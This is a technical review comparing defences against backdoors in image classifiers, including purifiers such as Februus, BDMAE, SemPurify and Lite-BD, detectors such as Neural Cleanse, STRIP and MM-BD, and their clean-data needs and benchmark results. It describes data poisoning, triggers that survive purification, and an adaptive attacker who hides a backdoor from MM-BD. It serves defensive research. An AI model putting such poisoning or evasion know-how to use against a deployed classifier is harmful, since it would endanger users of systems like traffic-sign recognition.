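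Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tested Februus on more networks and triggers, with weaker results. They replaced GradCAM with two newer versions to suit deeper networks, used the restoration models that Doan and colleagues had released, and reported the best result from three thresholds for each setting. With GradCAM++, the better of the two versions, 1.5% of attacks still succeeded on a small CIFAR-10 network like the original one, and 6.1% on the deeper ResNet18.

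The results for faces are harder to reconcile. Doan and colleagues used a VGG-16 network and reported no successful attacks and almost no loss of clean accuracy. On the same type of network with the same number of people, Sun and colleagues measured 16.1% attack success, and clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 80.5%. On a deeper network, ResNet50, it fell from 95.5% to 63.1%. Sun and colleagues averaged over several triggers and were proposing a rival method, but they favoured Februus by choosing its best threshold after the fact. They found that the choice of layer for the heatmap was critical. The original results probably depend on careful tuning for each network, so a defender would need to repeat the clean-image test on their own model before relying on them.

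### Why a cut-out fails on some triggers

In the mask-and-pattern formula of Neural Cleanse, a sticker's mask m is 1 in a small area and 0 elsewhere, so cutting out that area removes the whole trigger without damaging the rest of the picture. For a faint cartoon laid over the entire image, m might be 0.1 at every pixel, so every pixel keeps 90% of its original colour but also carries part of the trigger. Removing the whole cartoon would mean cutting out the entire image, which would leave nothing to classify. A warping trigger is harder still to remove, because the attacker shifts the existing image content instead of adding a pattern.

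*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers by what they do to pixels. High-visibility triggers replace them, semi-visibility triggers mix with them across the picture, and low-visibility triggers change them almost imperceptibly. Februus addresses only high-visibility triggers. Removing a semi-visibility trigger means separating two overlapping images, while a little noise is often enough to disrupt a low-visibility one.

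*Mask and Restore* (Sun et al.) proposes BDMAE, which has the same limitation but locates triggers differently. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images with most of their content missing. BDMAE divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, then repeatedly hides a random 75% of them and reconstructs them. It scores a patch as suspicious if the reconstruction looks unlike the original, since the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a hidden sticker, or if hiding the patch tends to change the classifier's label. BDMAE refines these scores over ten rounds, favouring suspicious patches that touch each other, and then rebuilds only the patches with high scores.

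Unlike Februus, BDMAE needs only the classifier's labels. With the default settings, the classifier labels about 45 altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But on a set of larger photographs with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, even with the larger of two autoencoders.

Sun and colleagues say they designed BDMAE for local triggers, and it never rebuilds more than a quarter of an image's patches. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on CIFAR-10. After BDMAE, attacks with a small patch succeeded 0.66% of the time, those with warping 57.27% and those with a faint cartoon over the whole picture 97.00%. BDMAE's repaired images were also usually closer to its inputs than the other purifiers' images in the comparison. This is a poor sign when the input contains a trigger,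 because an almost unchanged image still contains the trigger.

### Rebuilding the whole picture

The alternative is to damage the entire image enough to break any trigger and then restore it, usually with a diffusion model. ZIP (2023) blurs the image and uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. SampDetox (2024) adds light noise everywhere and heavier noise to areas that may contain a more visible trigger, then removes the noise. Neither method needs access to the classifier or assumes that the trigger is compact.

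If the image is only lightly damaged before restoration, enough of the trigger may remain for the diffusion model to reconstruct it. Heavy damage makes the model invent details, which matters most for tasks that depend on them. In Sun and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, an earlier diffusion method designed for adversarial examples, about 16% of attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded. The method also lowered clean accuracy, for example on faces, where small changes in detail can make one person look like another.

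Three teams tested ZIP and SampDetox on CIFAR-10 with patches of different sizes. The table shows the attack success rate that remained.

| Tested by | Patch size in pixels | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (SemPurify) | 2 × 2 | 0.90% | 1.04% |
| Li and colleagues (BDFirewall) | 3 × 3 | 81.10% | 14.12% |
| Miah and Bi (Lite-BD) | 6 × 6 | 100% | 98.8% |

*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026), the source of the last row, suggests that the diffusion models reconstructed the larger patch. The networks and settings also differed between the teams, so patch size may not explain the whole pattern. But a blur could plausibly erase four pixels and leave a 36-pixel square recognisable. The flower that Februus removed from CIFAR-10 images was 8 × 8 pixels, larger than any of these. Cutting out the trigger suits large, solid stickers, while rebuilding the picture suits faint triggers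 spread across it, so neither approach can simply replace the other.

BDFirewall applies both approaches in sequence. One network outlines any object that looks out of place, and another paints over it. A third estimates any faint overlay by treating the ordinary picture content as noise and removing it, then subtracts the overlay from the picture. Finally, the method adds light noise and removes it in 20 diffusion steps, compared with 1,000 for ZIP and 140 for SampDetox. When Li and colleagues switched off the first stage, attacks with visible patches kept a high success rate, so the later stages couldn't replace it.

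Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, BDFirewall reduced average attack success to 2.5% and average clean accuracy from 92.0% to 87.7%. It was less effective at restoring the correct label for images blended with a cartoon, and the classifier got 74.69% of these right after repair. Subtracting an estimated overlay inevitably also removes some of the picture.

### Restoring what the picture shows

SemPurify, published in October 2026, gives the diffusion model more information about what to restore. Before blurring the picture, it runs a separate image-tagging model that produces a list of tags and a detailed numerical description. A text-to-image model then restores the picture using the blurred version, the tags and the numerical description. This works only if the trigger doesn't mislead the tagging model. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a backdoored classifier labelled a church as a dog.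 The tagging model, which the attacker hadn't touched, still listed "church", "tower" and "spire", and the trigger added only two harmless tags.

Most of the benefit comes from the numerical description. In the patch attack, accuracy on clean photographs was 68.84% with the words alone, 83.21% with the numerical description alone and 83.18% with both. The words helped mainly when the trigger was a faint cartoon, presumably by indicating which of the two overlapping pictures the model should restore.

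Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with earlier purifiers on five attacks. The table gives average results for German traffic signs, where clean accuracy was 98.08% without a defence. It also gives the time per image, measured on larger photographs with a high-end graphics processor. DataElixir is a diffusion purifier that first tries to detect triggered images and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Method | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success | Accuracy on repaired triggered signs | Seconds per photograph |
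|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 97.34% | 26.23% | 65.74% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 81.30% | 6.77% | 75.29% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 94.83% | 13.62% | 34.34% | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 51.94% | 5.27% | 46.98% | 12.21 |
| SemPurify | 90.81% | 2.35% | 85.76% | 0.51 |

SampDetox's low attack success rate on the signs is misleading. SampDetox damaged the images so much that the classifier misread nearly half of the clean ones, and a classifier that can't recognise an image rarely chooses the attacker's class either. SampDetox did much better on larger photographs, where clean accuracy stayed at 85.65%, but 29.44% of attacks still succeeded. DataElixir's detection step protects clean images, but any trigger it misses reaches the classifier unchanged.

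SemPurify has the best overall balance in this comparison, which its own designers carried out. It still lowers clean accuracy on traffic signs by about seven points, so the classifier would misread roughly one clean sign in eleven instead of one in fifty. It also needs 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any of the others. That may be acceptable on a server but is a lot for a device in a car.

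### Purifying in a tenth of a second

Diffusion steps take most of the time, so Miah and Bi looked for a way to avoid them. They tested ten ways of altering and restoring a picture against five attacks. Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most. Lite-BD does the enlarging with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which breaks up patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The network was trained on natural images, so it is unlikely to recreate those patterns.

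Some triggers survive resizing, particularly smooth patterns and regular waves across the whole image. If the classifier's label is the same after resizing, Lite-BD removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad shading to fine texture, and checks whether the label changes. If the label never changes, Lite-BD treats the image as clean and returns the original. An attack using a wave pattern succeeded 95.3% of the time after resizing alone and 22.6% after both steps.

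This procedure takes a changed label to mean that a trigger has been removed, but a clean image can also change label because resizing blurred an important detail. Lite-BD then accepts the wrong label. Its loss of clean accuracy must come from such cases, since an image whose label never changes passes through unaltered. On CIFAR-10, the version with the best average results lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2% and attack success to 7.2%. On German traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 82.6% and 20.0% of attacks still succeeded. A visible patch on those signs still worked 54.4% of the time.

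Lite-BD took an average of 0.09 seconds per image on traffic signs, compared with 1.74 for ZIP and 5.91 for SampDetox. In those times, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 2.5, 48 and 164 metres. Doan and colleagues cite a limit of 100 milliseconds for driving. Februus and Lite-BD meet it, but BDMAE and SemPurify take two and five times that limit on larger photographs, even on a high-end processor.

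The slower purifiers may be more useful where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter, including for models that don't classify images. Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on a backdoored model that enlarges and sharpens images. The trigger made the model produce a picture of a black bug. On a scale where 1 means identical, purification reduced the output's similarity to the attacker's picture from 0.86 to 0.20. For clean inputs, similarity to the correct result also fell, from 0.89 to 0.78.

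## How much clean data does each defence need?

Februus trains its restorer on thousands of pictures from the classifier's own training set. A company that buys a finished sign classifier may have only a few hundred pictures of its own. Papers on backdoor defences often give the requirement as "clean data", but that covers four separate conditions: how many examples the defender has, whether they are correctly labelled, whether they resemble the model's training data, and how sure the defender is that none are poisoned.

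The table lists how much clean data each of the four main defences needs, based on their original experiments. Neural Cleanse and Februus each have two rows because they use data for two purposes.

| Defence and purpose | How many images | Labels | Where they came from | Free of poison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, finding a backdoor | The training set, or half the test set | Not used in the search | Same dataset as the model | Assumed |
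| Neural Cleanse, repairing the model | 10% of the training set (all of it for PubFig) | Needed | The training set | Assumed, and poison weakens the repair |
| Activation clustering | The whole training set | Uses the given labels, right or wrong | The training set | No |
| STRIP | 10 to 100 to blend with each input, and 2,000 to measure clean entropies | Not needed | Held-out images from the same dataset | Assumed |
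| Februus, training the restorer | 4,591 to 50,000 | Not needed | The training set | Assumed |
| Februus, setting the threshold | A held-out test set | Needed | Same dataset as the model | Assumed |

### What the labels are for

Wang and colleagues assume that anyone using Neural Cleanse has correctly labelled examples, but the search for a trigger doesn't use the labels. It pushes every image towards a candidate class, whatever the image shows. The repair does need labels, because the model has to learn that a stop sign with the reconstructed trigger is still a stop sign. So does the modified search for source-specific backdoors, which uses images from one original class at a time.

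STRIP needs no labels. Gao and colleagues write that they use neither the label of the incoming picture nor those of the held-out pictures. Doan and colleagues list STRIP among the methods that need costly labelled data, but this seems to be a mistake.

According to its abstract, Februus works without "costly labeled data". The restorer needs no labels, because it only has to fill gaps in ordinary pictures. But Doan and colleagues choose the threshold for cutting by measuring accuracy on a held-out test set, which requires labels. They assume that every defender already has such a set for checking the model. Februus as tested therefore needs more labels than STRIP. A defender without labels could probably set the threshold by counting how many clean images change class after the repair. A backdoored model classifies most clean images correctly, so a change of class would usually mean that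 the repair had done damage.

### Trusted data and suspect data

Two papers seem to contradict each other about activation clustering. Chen and colleagues write that their approach "does not require any trusted data", and present this as its main advance over earlier defences, some of which needed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images of handwritten digits. Gao and colleagues compare four defences and mark activation clustering as the only one that requires access to "Trojaned samples".

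Activation clustering needs no trusted data, meaning data that someone has verified. The defender trains on the suspect dataset and looks for groups within it. The defender must therefore have that dataset, including any poisoned examples, so a buyer who never saw the training data can't use the method.

Activation clustering doesn't require the defender to already know any examples of the trigger, though the wording "access to Trojaned samples" could suggest otherwise. It runs the same way on a dataset with no poison.

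A small trusted set would still help set the silhouette threshold, and some later filters, such as confusion training and SCR, can't work without one. A company whose data all comes from the web first has to find a source of trusted images.

### How few images are enough?

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor without the training set. Wang and colleagues repeated their detection test using half of each test set, and the anomaly index again separated all six backdoored models from the clean ones. For PubFig, half the test set is 325 pictures of 65 people, or five per person. For the two Trojan Attack models, it is 5,000 pictures of 2,622 people, or about two per person.

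With even less data, false alarms may become a problem. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, and it wrongly flagged 13 of 30 clean models. The small number of images may not be the cause, because they were testing a rival to their own method and used different networks. ABS, which needs only one image per class, wrongly flagged two of the same 30 models.

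Repair needs more clean data. Wang and colleagues use a tenth of the original training set, which is about 3,500 images for German traffic signs and about 37,600 for YouTube Face. They report that the result depends little on the amount of data, but they give no figures for smaller amounts. Their choice of data also fits poorly with one of their reasons for repairing models, which is that some users don't have the original training data.

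Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, repaired a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with Neural Cleanse using 1,000 clean images, and 18.83% of attacks still succeeded. In the original experiment, which used about 3,500 images, 0.14% succeeded. The two experiments also differed in the target class and the poisoned share of the training data, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the number of images.

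For STRIP, the number of images determines how accurately the defender can set the false rejection rate. In the CIFAR-10 example, the clean entropies had a standard deviation of 0.30, and the boundary was 2.33 standard deviations below their mean. If the entropies follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a boundary estimated from n images is:

√(1/n + 2.33² / 2n) × 0.30 ≈ 0.58 / √n

With 100 images, this is about 0.06, on a boundary of 0.27. A defender aiming for a false rejection rate of 1% could easily end up between 0.3% and 2.6%. With 2,000 images, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A few hundred unlabelled images would therefore be enough to start with, and the defender can add more while the system is running, as long as they contain no triggers.

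Februus needs more data than STRIP because it has to train a network to restore images. The network for Belgian traffic signs was trained on 4,591 pictures, about an eighth as many as the one for German signs, but Februus still blocked nearly all attacks on the Belgian signs. Doan and colleagues suggest that more unlabelled pictures would help the network restore large gaps.

### When the clean set contains poison

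Most experiments use a clean set that researchers know is clean. A company that draws its clean set from the same web pages as its training data can't be sure of this. Zeng and colleagues measured how a few poisoned examples in the clean set affect five defences of different kinds. They used a standard patch attack to poison the set for four of the defences and wrong labels for the fifth.

| Defence and what it does | Clean set | Poisoned examples in it | Result with a clean set | Result with poison |
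|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 100 images | 1 | Finds 99.95% of poison | Finds 3.11% |
| MNTD, judges whether a model is backdoored | 1,000 images | 10 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| I-BAU, repairs a model | 1,000 images | 8 | 12.58% attack success | 81.82% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse, repairs a model | 1,000 images | 30 | 18.83% attack success | 62.67% attack success |
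| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 100 images | 20 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% accuracy |

The abstract of *META-SIFT* describes a dramatic deterioration in defence performance with less than 1% poison, but only one of these five results, I-BAU's, used less than 1%. The Frequency Detector and MNTD results used exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse's used 3% and MW-Net's used 20%. Even so, a single poisoned image out of 100 made the Frequency Detector far worse than guessing.

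Poison undoes a repair because the repair is a form of training. A poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" teaches the model the backdoor again while the other examples are meant to remove it. Both I-BAU and Neural Cleanse add a trigger to some of the clean images and keep their correct labels. According to Zeng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse does this to more of the images, so it takes more poison to outweigh them. The original Neural Cleanse recipe adds the trigger to a fifth of the images, or 200 out of 1,000. One possible reason 30 poisoned images could compete with 200 corrected ones is that the reconstructed trigger isn't an exact copy of the attacker's, so the model can learn to ignore the copy while still responding to the original.

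The search that comes before the repair is probably less sensitive to images that contain the trigger. The model already assigns these images to the target class, so they hardly affect the search for that class. In searches for the other classes, the mask would have to overcome the trigger as well as the rest of the image, which should make those masks larger and the target class easier to spot.

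Zeng and colleagues didn't test STRIP, but its formula can be used to estimate roughly how much poison it could tolerate. In the CIFAR-10 example, triggered images have an entropy of almost zero. If 1% of the images used to set the boundary carried the trigger, they would lower the mean slightly and raise the standard deviation. The boundary would fall from 0.27 to about 0.23, which would make little difference in that model. At 10%, the boundary would fall below zero and STRIP would never raise an alarm. A defender who plotted the entropies would see a separate group near zero before the boundary fell that far.

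### Finding clean examples in a suspect dataset

Checking a few hundred images by hand does not guarantee a clean set. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned examples with wrong labels, and much better than automated methods, but still missed many. When the attack kept the correct labels and changed the images only slightly, people did about as well as random selection. An inspector would see nothing wrong with a stop sign that is labelled "stop" and has only a faint change in its pixels.

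They also tried existing outlier detectors, selecting the examples that each detector ranked as most normal. Precision is the share of selected examples that are clean. For an attack called Narcissus, which keeps correct labels, random selection had a precision of 90%. The best of the five detectors, a method based on spectral signatures, reached 94%, but it did slightly worse than random selection on two other attacks. The worst detector had a precision of 0% on Narcissus, meaning every example it picked was poisoned. None of these results is good enough, since one poisoned image in 100 can ruin a defence.

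Finding a clean set is easier in one respect than removing all the poison. The set can be small, so the defender can discard any doubtful example. Zeng and colleagues note that effective defences often need a clean set smaller than 1% of the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 is fewer than 500 of 50,000 images.

META-SIFT relies on poisoned data differing in some way from clean data. As in exclusionary reclassification, a model trained only on clean examples should therefore disagree with the labels of poisoned ones. META-SIFT looks for the division of the dataset into parts A and B that makes this disagreement as large as possible:

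choose A and B to maximise loss(B, model trained on A)

Trying every way to divide the dataset into two parts is impossible, and each attempt would require training a model. META-SIFT instead gives each example a continuous weight for how likely it is to belong to one part or the other, and uses gradients to adjust the weights while the model trains. For reliability, it repeats the process on randomly altered versions of the examples and combines the weights. It then keeps only the examples that look most clearly clean.

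Zeng and colleagues report that their method selected clean examples with 100% precision under a wide range of attacks, in tests on four datasets with 12 attack settings. Defences worked about as well with the selected examples as with randomly chosen clean ones, and sometimes better. The method would presumably have more trouble if a clean model already classified the poisoned examples as the attacker wants, because their loss would be low.

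### Images synthesised from the model

A buyer with no suitable pictures could try to get them from the model. *DeepInspect* (2019) uses model inversion, which reconstructs typical inputs for each class from a trained classifier. It then searches for triggers much as Neural Cleanse does, but with these synthetic images instead of real ones.

Doan and colleagues compare DeepInspect's published results for German traffic signs with those of Neural Cleanse. After repair, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with DeepInspect and 0.14% with Neural Cleanse. They describe DeepInspect's results as less favourable, but its accuracy was higher, at 97.1% compared with 92.91%. The figures come from separate experiments on different models, so neither gap is strong evidence about the synthetic images. According to a note to the comparison, the rival methods reached these accuracies after retraining on clean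 labelled data, although the same table lists DeepInspect as not needing any. It is therefore unclear whether synthetic images alone would have been enough for the repair.

Images reconstructed from a backdoored model may also contain traces of the backdoor. The outlier detector that scored 0% on Narcissus used model inversion to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then selected the examples closest to it. The reconstructed image of the target class presumably resembled the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. A detector that averaged the real images of each class instead reached 90%. DeepInspect uses its synthetic images differently, so this isn't direct evidence against it, but it is a reason for caution about any data that comes from the suspect model.

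### Detecting a backdoor without any images

MM-BD avoids the problem because it doesn't need images that look like members of a class. MM-BD measures how far one class's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, can rise above all the others for any possible input. If g_c(x) is the score of class c for input x, this maximum margin is:

margin(c) = max over x of [g_c(x) − highest score of any other class for x]

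The method starts from an image of random pixels and changes it step by step to increase the margin, keeping the pixel values within their normal range. It repeats this from 30 random starting points for each class and keeps the largest margin. The final images don't have to resemble anything, and the method makes no assumption about whether the trigger is a sticker, a faint overlay or a warp.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large margin because a trigger looks nearly the same in every poisoned example. Photographs of birds vary in species, angle and lighting, so no single feature appears in all of them. A repeated trigger is easy to overfit, so the model learns to raise the target class's score strongly when the trigger is present and to suppress the other classes' scores.

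They illustrate this with a simple linear model, in which the scores are weighted sums of the pixels. Suppose the model classifies every training example with a margin of at least τ. Let x be a clean image from class s, v a trigger added to it and t the target class. Then:

g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ

In a linear model, the score of x + v is the score of x plus the score of v. Adding the two lines therefore cancels x:

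g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel a margin of at least τ for the original class and then produce a margin of at least τ for the target class, so on its own it favours the target by at least 2τ. An ordinary example only needs a margin of τ. Both figures are minimums, so a clean class could still have a larger maximum margin than the target class, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

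To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD sets it aside and fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other classes. It then calculates how likely a maximum that large would be if all the classes were clean, and flags the model if the probability is below 5%.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 with five triggers, each in a source-specific version and one that worked on all other classes, using 30 models for each version. MM-BD found the backdoor and identified the right target class in 91% of models on average, with results ranging from 77% for a source-specific patch to 100%. It doesn't use images from the original classes, so it needs no assumption about which of them the trigger works on. It took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

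It also flagged four of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, well above the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. With ten classes, only nine margins are available for fitting the distribution. On CIFAR-100, where 99 margins are available, it raised no false alarms on 30 clean models. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but reduced average detection to 82.3%.

Clean models can also have large margins. MM-BD wrongly flagged clean models trained on data in which one class was much larger than the others, though moderate imbalance did not have this effect. Weak backdoors are harder to detect. In attacks that kept correct labels, MM-BD found one of ten backdoors when the attack success rate was 11%, six when it was 65% and all ten when it was 94%. If every class is a target, there are no clean margins for comparison, so the defender needs a threshold from other models.

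An attacker who controls training and knows about MM-BD can hide the large margin it relies on. In one test, MM-BD missed such an attack, which still succeeded 96.04% of the time. Clean accuracy was 88.75%, compared with about 91% for ordinary backdoored models. The extra training took 642 minutes, while training an ordinary model took 35, but that would be unlikely to deter a determined supplier.

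### Repairing a model with 20 images per class

A defender who finds a backdoor without clean data still needs some to repair the model. Wang, Xiang and colleagues propose keeping the learned weights and capping each neuron's activation. The caps start too high to have any effect, and the method lowers them as far as it can while the model keeps nearly the same class scores on the clean images and classifies at least 95% of them correctly. Activations from ordinary images mostly stay below the caps, but a trigger that works by producing very large activations loses its effect.

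With 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, limiting activations reduced attack success from above 90% to between 1.8% and 12.2% for four of the five triggers. With 500 per class, success for those four fell below 2.5%. The fifth trigger, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture, still worked 99% of the time with 20 images per class and more than half the time with 500. It produces activations only slightly larger than normal, so no limit can block it without also affecting clean pictures.

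For comparison, they repaired the same models with Neural Cleanse, using 500 images per class. This is a tenth of the training set, the same fraction as in the original method. Attack success rates for the same four triggers still ranged from 13% to 93%. The amount of clean data evidently matters less than whether the repair suits the trigger.

### Smaller clean sets in 2025 and 2026

Several newer defences reduce one of the four requirements. TED++ (2025) needs only five clean images per class, CLIP-Inspector (2026) can use unlabelled images unrelated to the task, and TRIM (2026) needs no clean data.

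Lite-BD and SemPurify, both from 2026, use networks that others have already trained on large collections of general images, so the defender does not have to train a restorer on their own pictures. Whoever trained those networks needed clean data instead, and the defender has to trust that the networks contain no backdoor. General images may also be a poor match for a specialised task. Lite-BD lost about twice as much clean accuracy on German traffic signs as on CIFAR-10, and a restorer trained on similar signs might have done less damage.

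## How accurate are the defences when compared side by side?

A defender with enough clean data to run several defences still has to choose which to rely on. The original papers don't settle this, because their headline figures measure different things.

| Defence | What the figure describes | Headline result | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Whole models | All six backdoored models distinguished from their clean versions | 12 models |
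| Activation clustering | Training examples | F1 score near 100% | Every training example in three datasets |
| STRIP | Incoming inputs | 0.46% false acceptance at 1% false rejection | 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs per trigger |
| Februus | Triggered inputs after repair | 0% to 0.25% attack success | 2,534 to 12,630 test images per dataset |

These figures can't easily be converted into one another. A filter for training data can miss many poisoned examples and still stop an attack. In one test, spectral signatures left 23% of the poisoned images in the training set, but only 2.0% of attacks succeeded after retraining. By contrast, if STRIP missed 23% of triggered inputs, up to 23% of attacks could succeed.

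Neural Cleanse's perfect score is also based on only six backdoored models. A method that catches 61% of backdoored models would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all six.

### STRIP against three rivals

Gao and colleagues compare STRIP with activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet in a table with a single column for "detection capability". The column contains an F1 score for activation clustering, a percentage of models for Neural Cleanse, and error rates on inputs for SentiNet and STRIP, so only the last two use the same measures. SentiNet has a false acceptance rate of 5.74% and a false rejection rate of 6.04%, compared with 0.46% and 1% for STRIP.

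According to a footnote, the two sets of rates come from different datasets because SentiNet's designers did not test it on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The choice of dataset matters because SentiNet was much less accurate on road signs than on faces. STRIP's results were also uneven. Its average seems to combine a miss rate of 1.85%, for digits with the square trigger, with three rates of zero. Averaging all five published results would give 0.37%.

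The same table lists Neural Cleanse and SentiNet as black-box methods. Gao and colleagues define a white-box method as one that needs access to the model's inner neurons. But Neural Cleanse searches with gradients, which require access to the model's interior, and SentiNet makes its heatmaps from the activations of an inner layer.

Gao and colleagues also object that Neural Cleanse applies one threshold to every model, and they think users would have to train reference models to set it. Users can run the method without reference models because the usual threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution, but several later tests suggest that 2 doesn't suit every model.

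### Februus against model repair

Doan and colleagues compare Februus with methods that repair the model, using published results for German traffic signs, a dataset that all the methods share. In their table, Februus has an attack success rate of 0.00% and an accuracy of 96.64%, while Neural Cleanse has 0.14% and 92.91%.

The two accuracies were measured on different images. Neural Cleanse's 92.91% is the accuracy on clean signs after repairing the model, while Februus's 96.64% is the accuracy on triggered signs after repairing the images. On clean signs, Februus's accuracy was 95.13%. The models also started from slightly different accuracies, 96.51% for Neural Cleanse and 96.78% for Februus. Neural Cleanse therefore lowered accuracy on clean signs by 3.60 percentage points and Februus by 1.65, so Februus still does better, but by about two points instead of nearly four.

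Doan and colleagues also write that Neural Cleanse can't detect triggers larger than 8 × 8 pixels, citing Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse paper. But that paper gives a limit of 14 × 14 pixels for German traffic signs, three times the area.

The table lists Februus as able to block a 16 × 16 trigger, but omits the fall in accuracy to 80.61% at that size.

### Two defences on the same networks

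Testing several defences on the same backdoored models avoids most of these problems. Veldanda and Garg (2020) did this with nine networks in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, and looked for the training settings that made each attack most effective. They measured how often attacks still succeeded after Neural Cleanse repaired the model, and the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed at a false rejection rate of 3%. The table shows the results for the seven networks with a single trigger.

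| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence | After Neural Cleanse | Given the target class? | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each class sent to the next | 95.91% | Failed | No | 99.22% |
| Digits, fixed noise | 100% | 4.77% | Yes | 43.45% |
| CIFAR-10, triangle and square together | 99.90% | 99.82% | Yes | 22.22% |
| German traffic signs, Post-it note | 99.82% | 12.39% | No | 100% |
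| German traffic signs, photo filter | 90.06% | 28.99% | No | 99.95% |
| YouTube Face, sunglasses | 99.98% | 38.09% | Yes | 10.34% |
| YouTube Face, lipstick | 91.51% | 28.44% | Yes | 18.42% |

Neural Cleanse did better on traffic signs and STRIP on faces. Veldanda and Garg generously count a defence as successful if less than 20% of attacks get through, but neither defence succeeded on more than three of the nine networks.

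Veldanda and Garg also helped Neural Cleanse by supplying the attacker's chosen class for six of the nine networks. A real defender doesn't know this class, and finding it is half of what the method is supposed to do. Without this help, Neural Cleanse met the 20% standard only for the Post-it note, the case it was designed for. Even then, 12.39% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.14% in the original experiment on the same dataset.

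STRIP's result for the Post-it note is harder to explain. STRIP was designed for this kind of trigger, a sticker that sends any sign to one class. It missed no triggered signs in Gao and colleagues' test on this dataset, but missed all of them in Veldanda and Garg's. The two tests used different networks and stickers, and the position of the Post-it note varied between images. Blending strength could also matter, because a heavy blend may hide a small sticker along with the sign. Veldanda and Garg don't report a cause, so a defender can't tell from these two tests which result to expect.

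Two further face recognition networks were each backdoored with three triggers, namely lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses. In one network, all three triggers led to the same person, and Neural Cleanse, again given the target, reduced every trigger's success rate to below 9%. In the other, each trigger led to a different person, and the sunglasses still worked 95.68% of the time after the repair. In both networks, STRIP missed more than half of the inputs with coloured eyebrows, but at most 16% of those with lipstick or sunglasses.

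### Neural Cleanse on deeper networks

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested Neural Cleanse on a task that should have been easy. Their trigger was a plain white shape that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on every class. They used four kinds of network, 19 to 152 layers deep, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each combination, they trained one clean and one backdoored model and ran the published Neural Cleanse code on both.

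Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly for only one of the eight combinations, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. For two combinations it flagged both the clean and the backdoored model, and for the other five it flagged neither. In total, it caught three of eight backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of eight clean ones. Attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on every backdoored model, so weak backdoors can't explain the misses. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers looked more like ordinary images from the target class than like the white shape.

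Qiu and colleagues also prove that the anomaly index can't work for a model with two classes, such as one that sorts parts into sound and faulty. Suppose the reconstructed masks have sizes t₁ and t₂, with t₁ smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes are the same distance from it, and the median deviation is that distance too:

anomaly index = [(t₂ − t₁) / 2] / [1.4826 × (t₂ − t₁) / 2] = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

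With two classes, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is always 0.67, however small the trigger is. This is below the threshold of 2, so the method passes every two-class model. The test is also weak with three classes, because the index exceeds 2 only if the gap in size between the smallest and middle masks is more than about three times the gap between the middle and largest. A defender with so few classes would have to inspect the reconstructed triggers directly.

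Qiu and colleagues still consider Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model-inspection methods they tried. ABS, which looks for neurons that control a class, detected the backdoor when half of the training images were poisoned but missed it when 11% were, even though the attack still succeeded nearly every time. The original ABS experiments included poisoning rates of 1% and 9%, but the results were combined into one score, so it isn't clear how well ABS did at each rate.

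The third method, MNTD, trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. Its designers reported a high AUROC, but a user checking a single model needs a threshold to decide whether it is backdoored. When Qiu and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of MNTD's own training models, it classified new models with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The new models' scores had shifted far above the threshold, so all or nearly all of them were classified as backdoored.

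### Larger benchmarks

Both of these studies use one network per attack, so their results may depend on chance. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that attack success often varies greatly between repeated runs because the attacker poisons a different random set of images each time. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reduce this problem by training ten backdoored models for each attack and setting, and testing each with 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs.

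TrojanZoo covers eight attacks and includes activation clustering, STRIP and Neural Cleanse among its 14 defences. It uses activation clustering to detect triggered inputs at run time rather than to find poisoned examples in the training set, so its scores for that method don't apply to the original use. It omits Februus but includes three simpler ways of altering the input.

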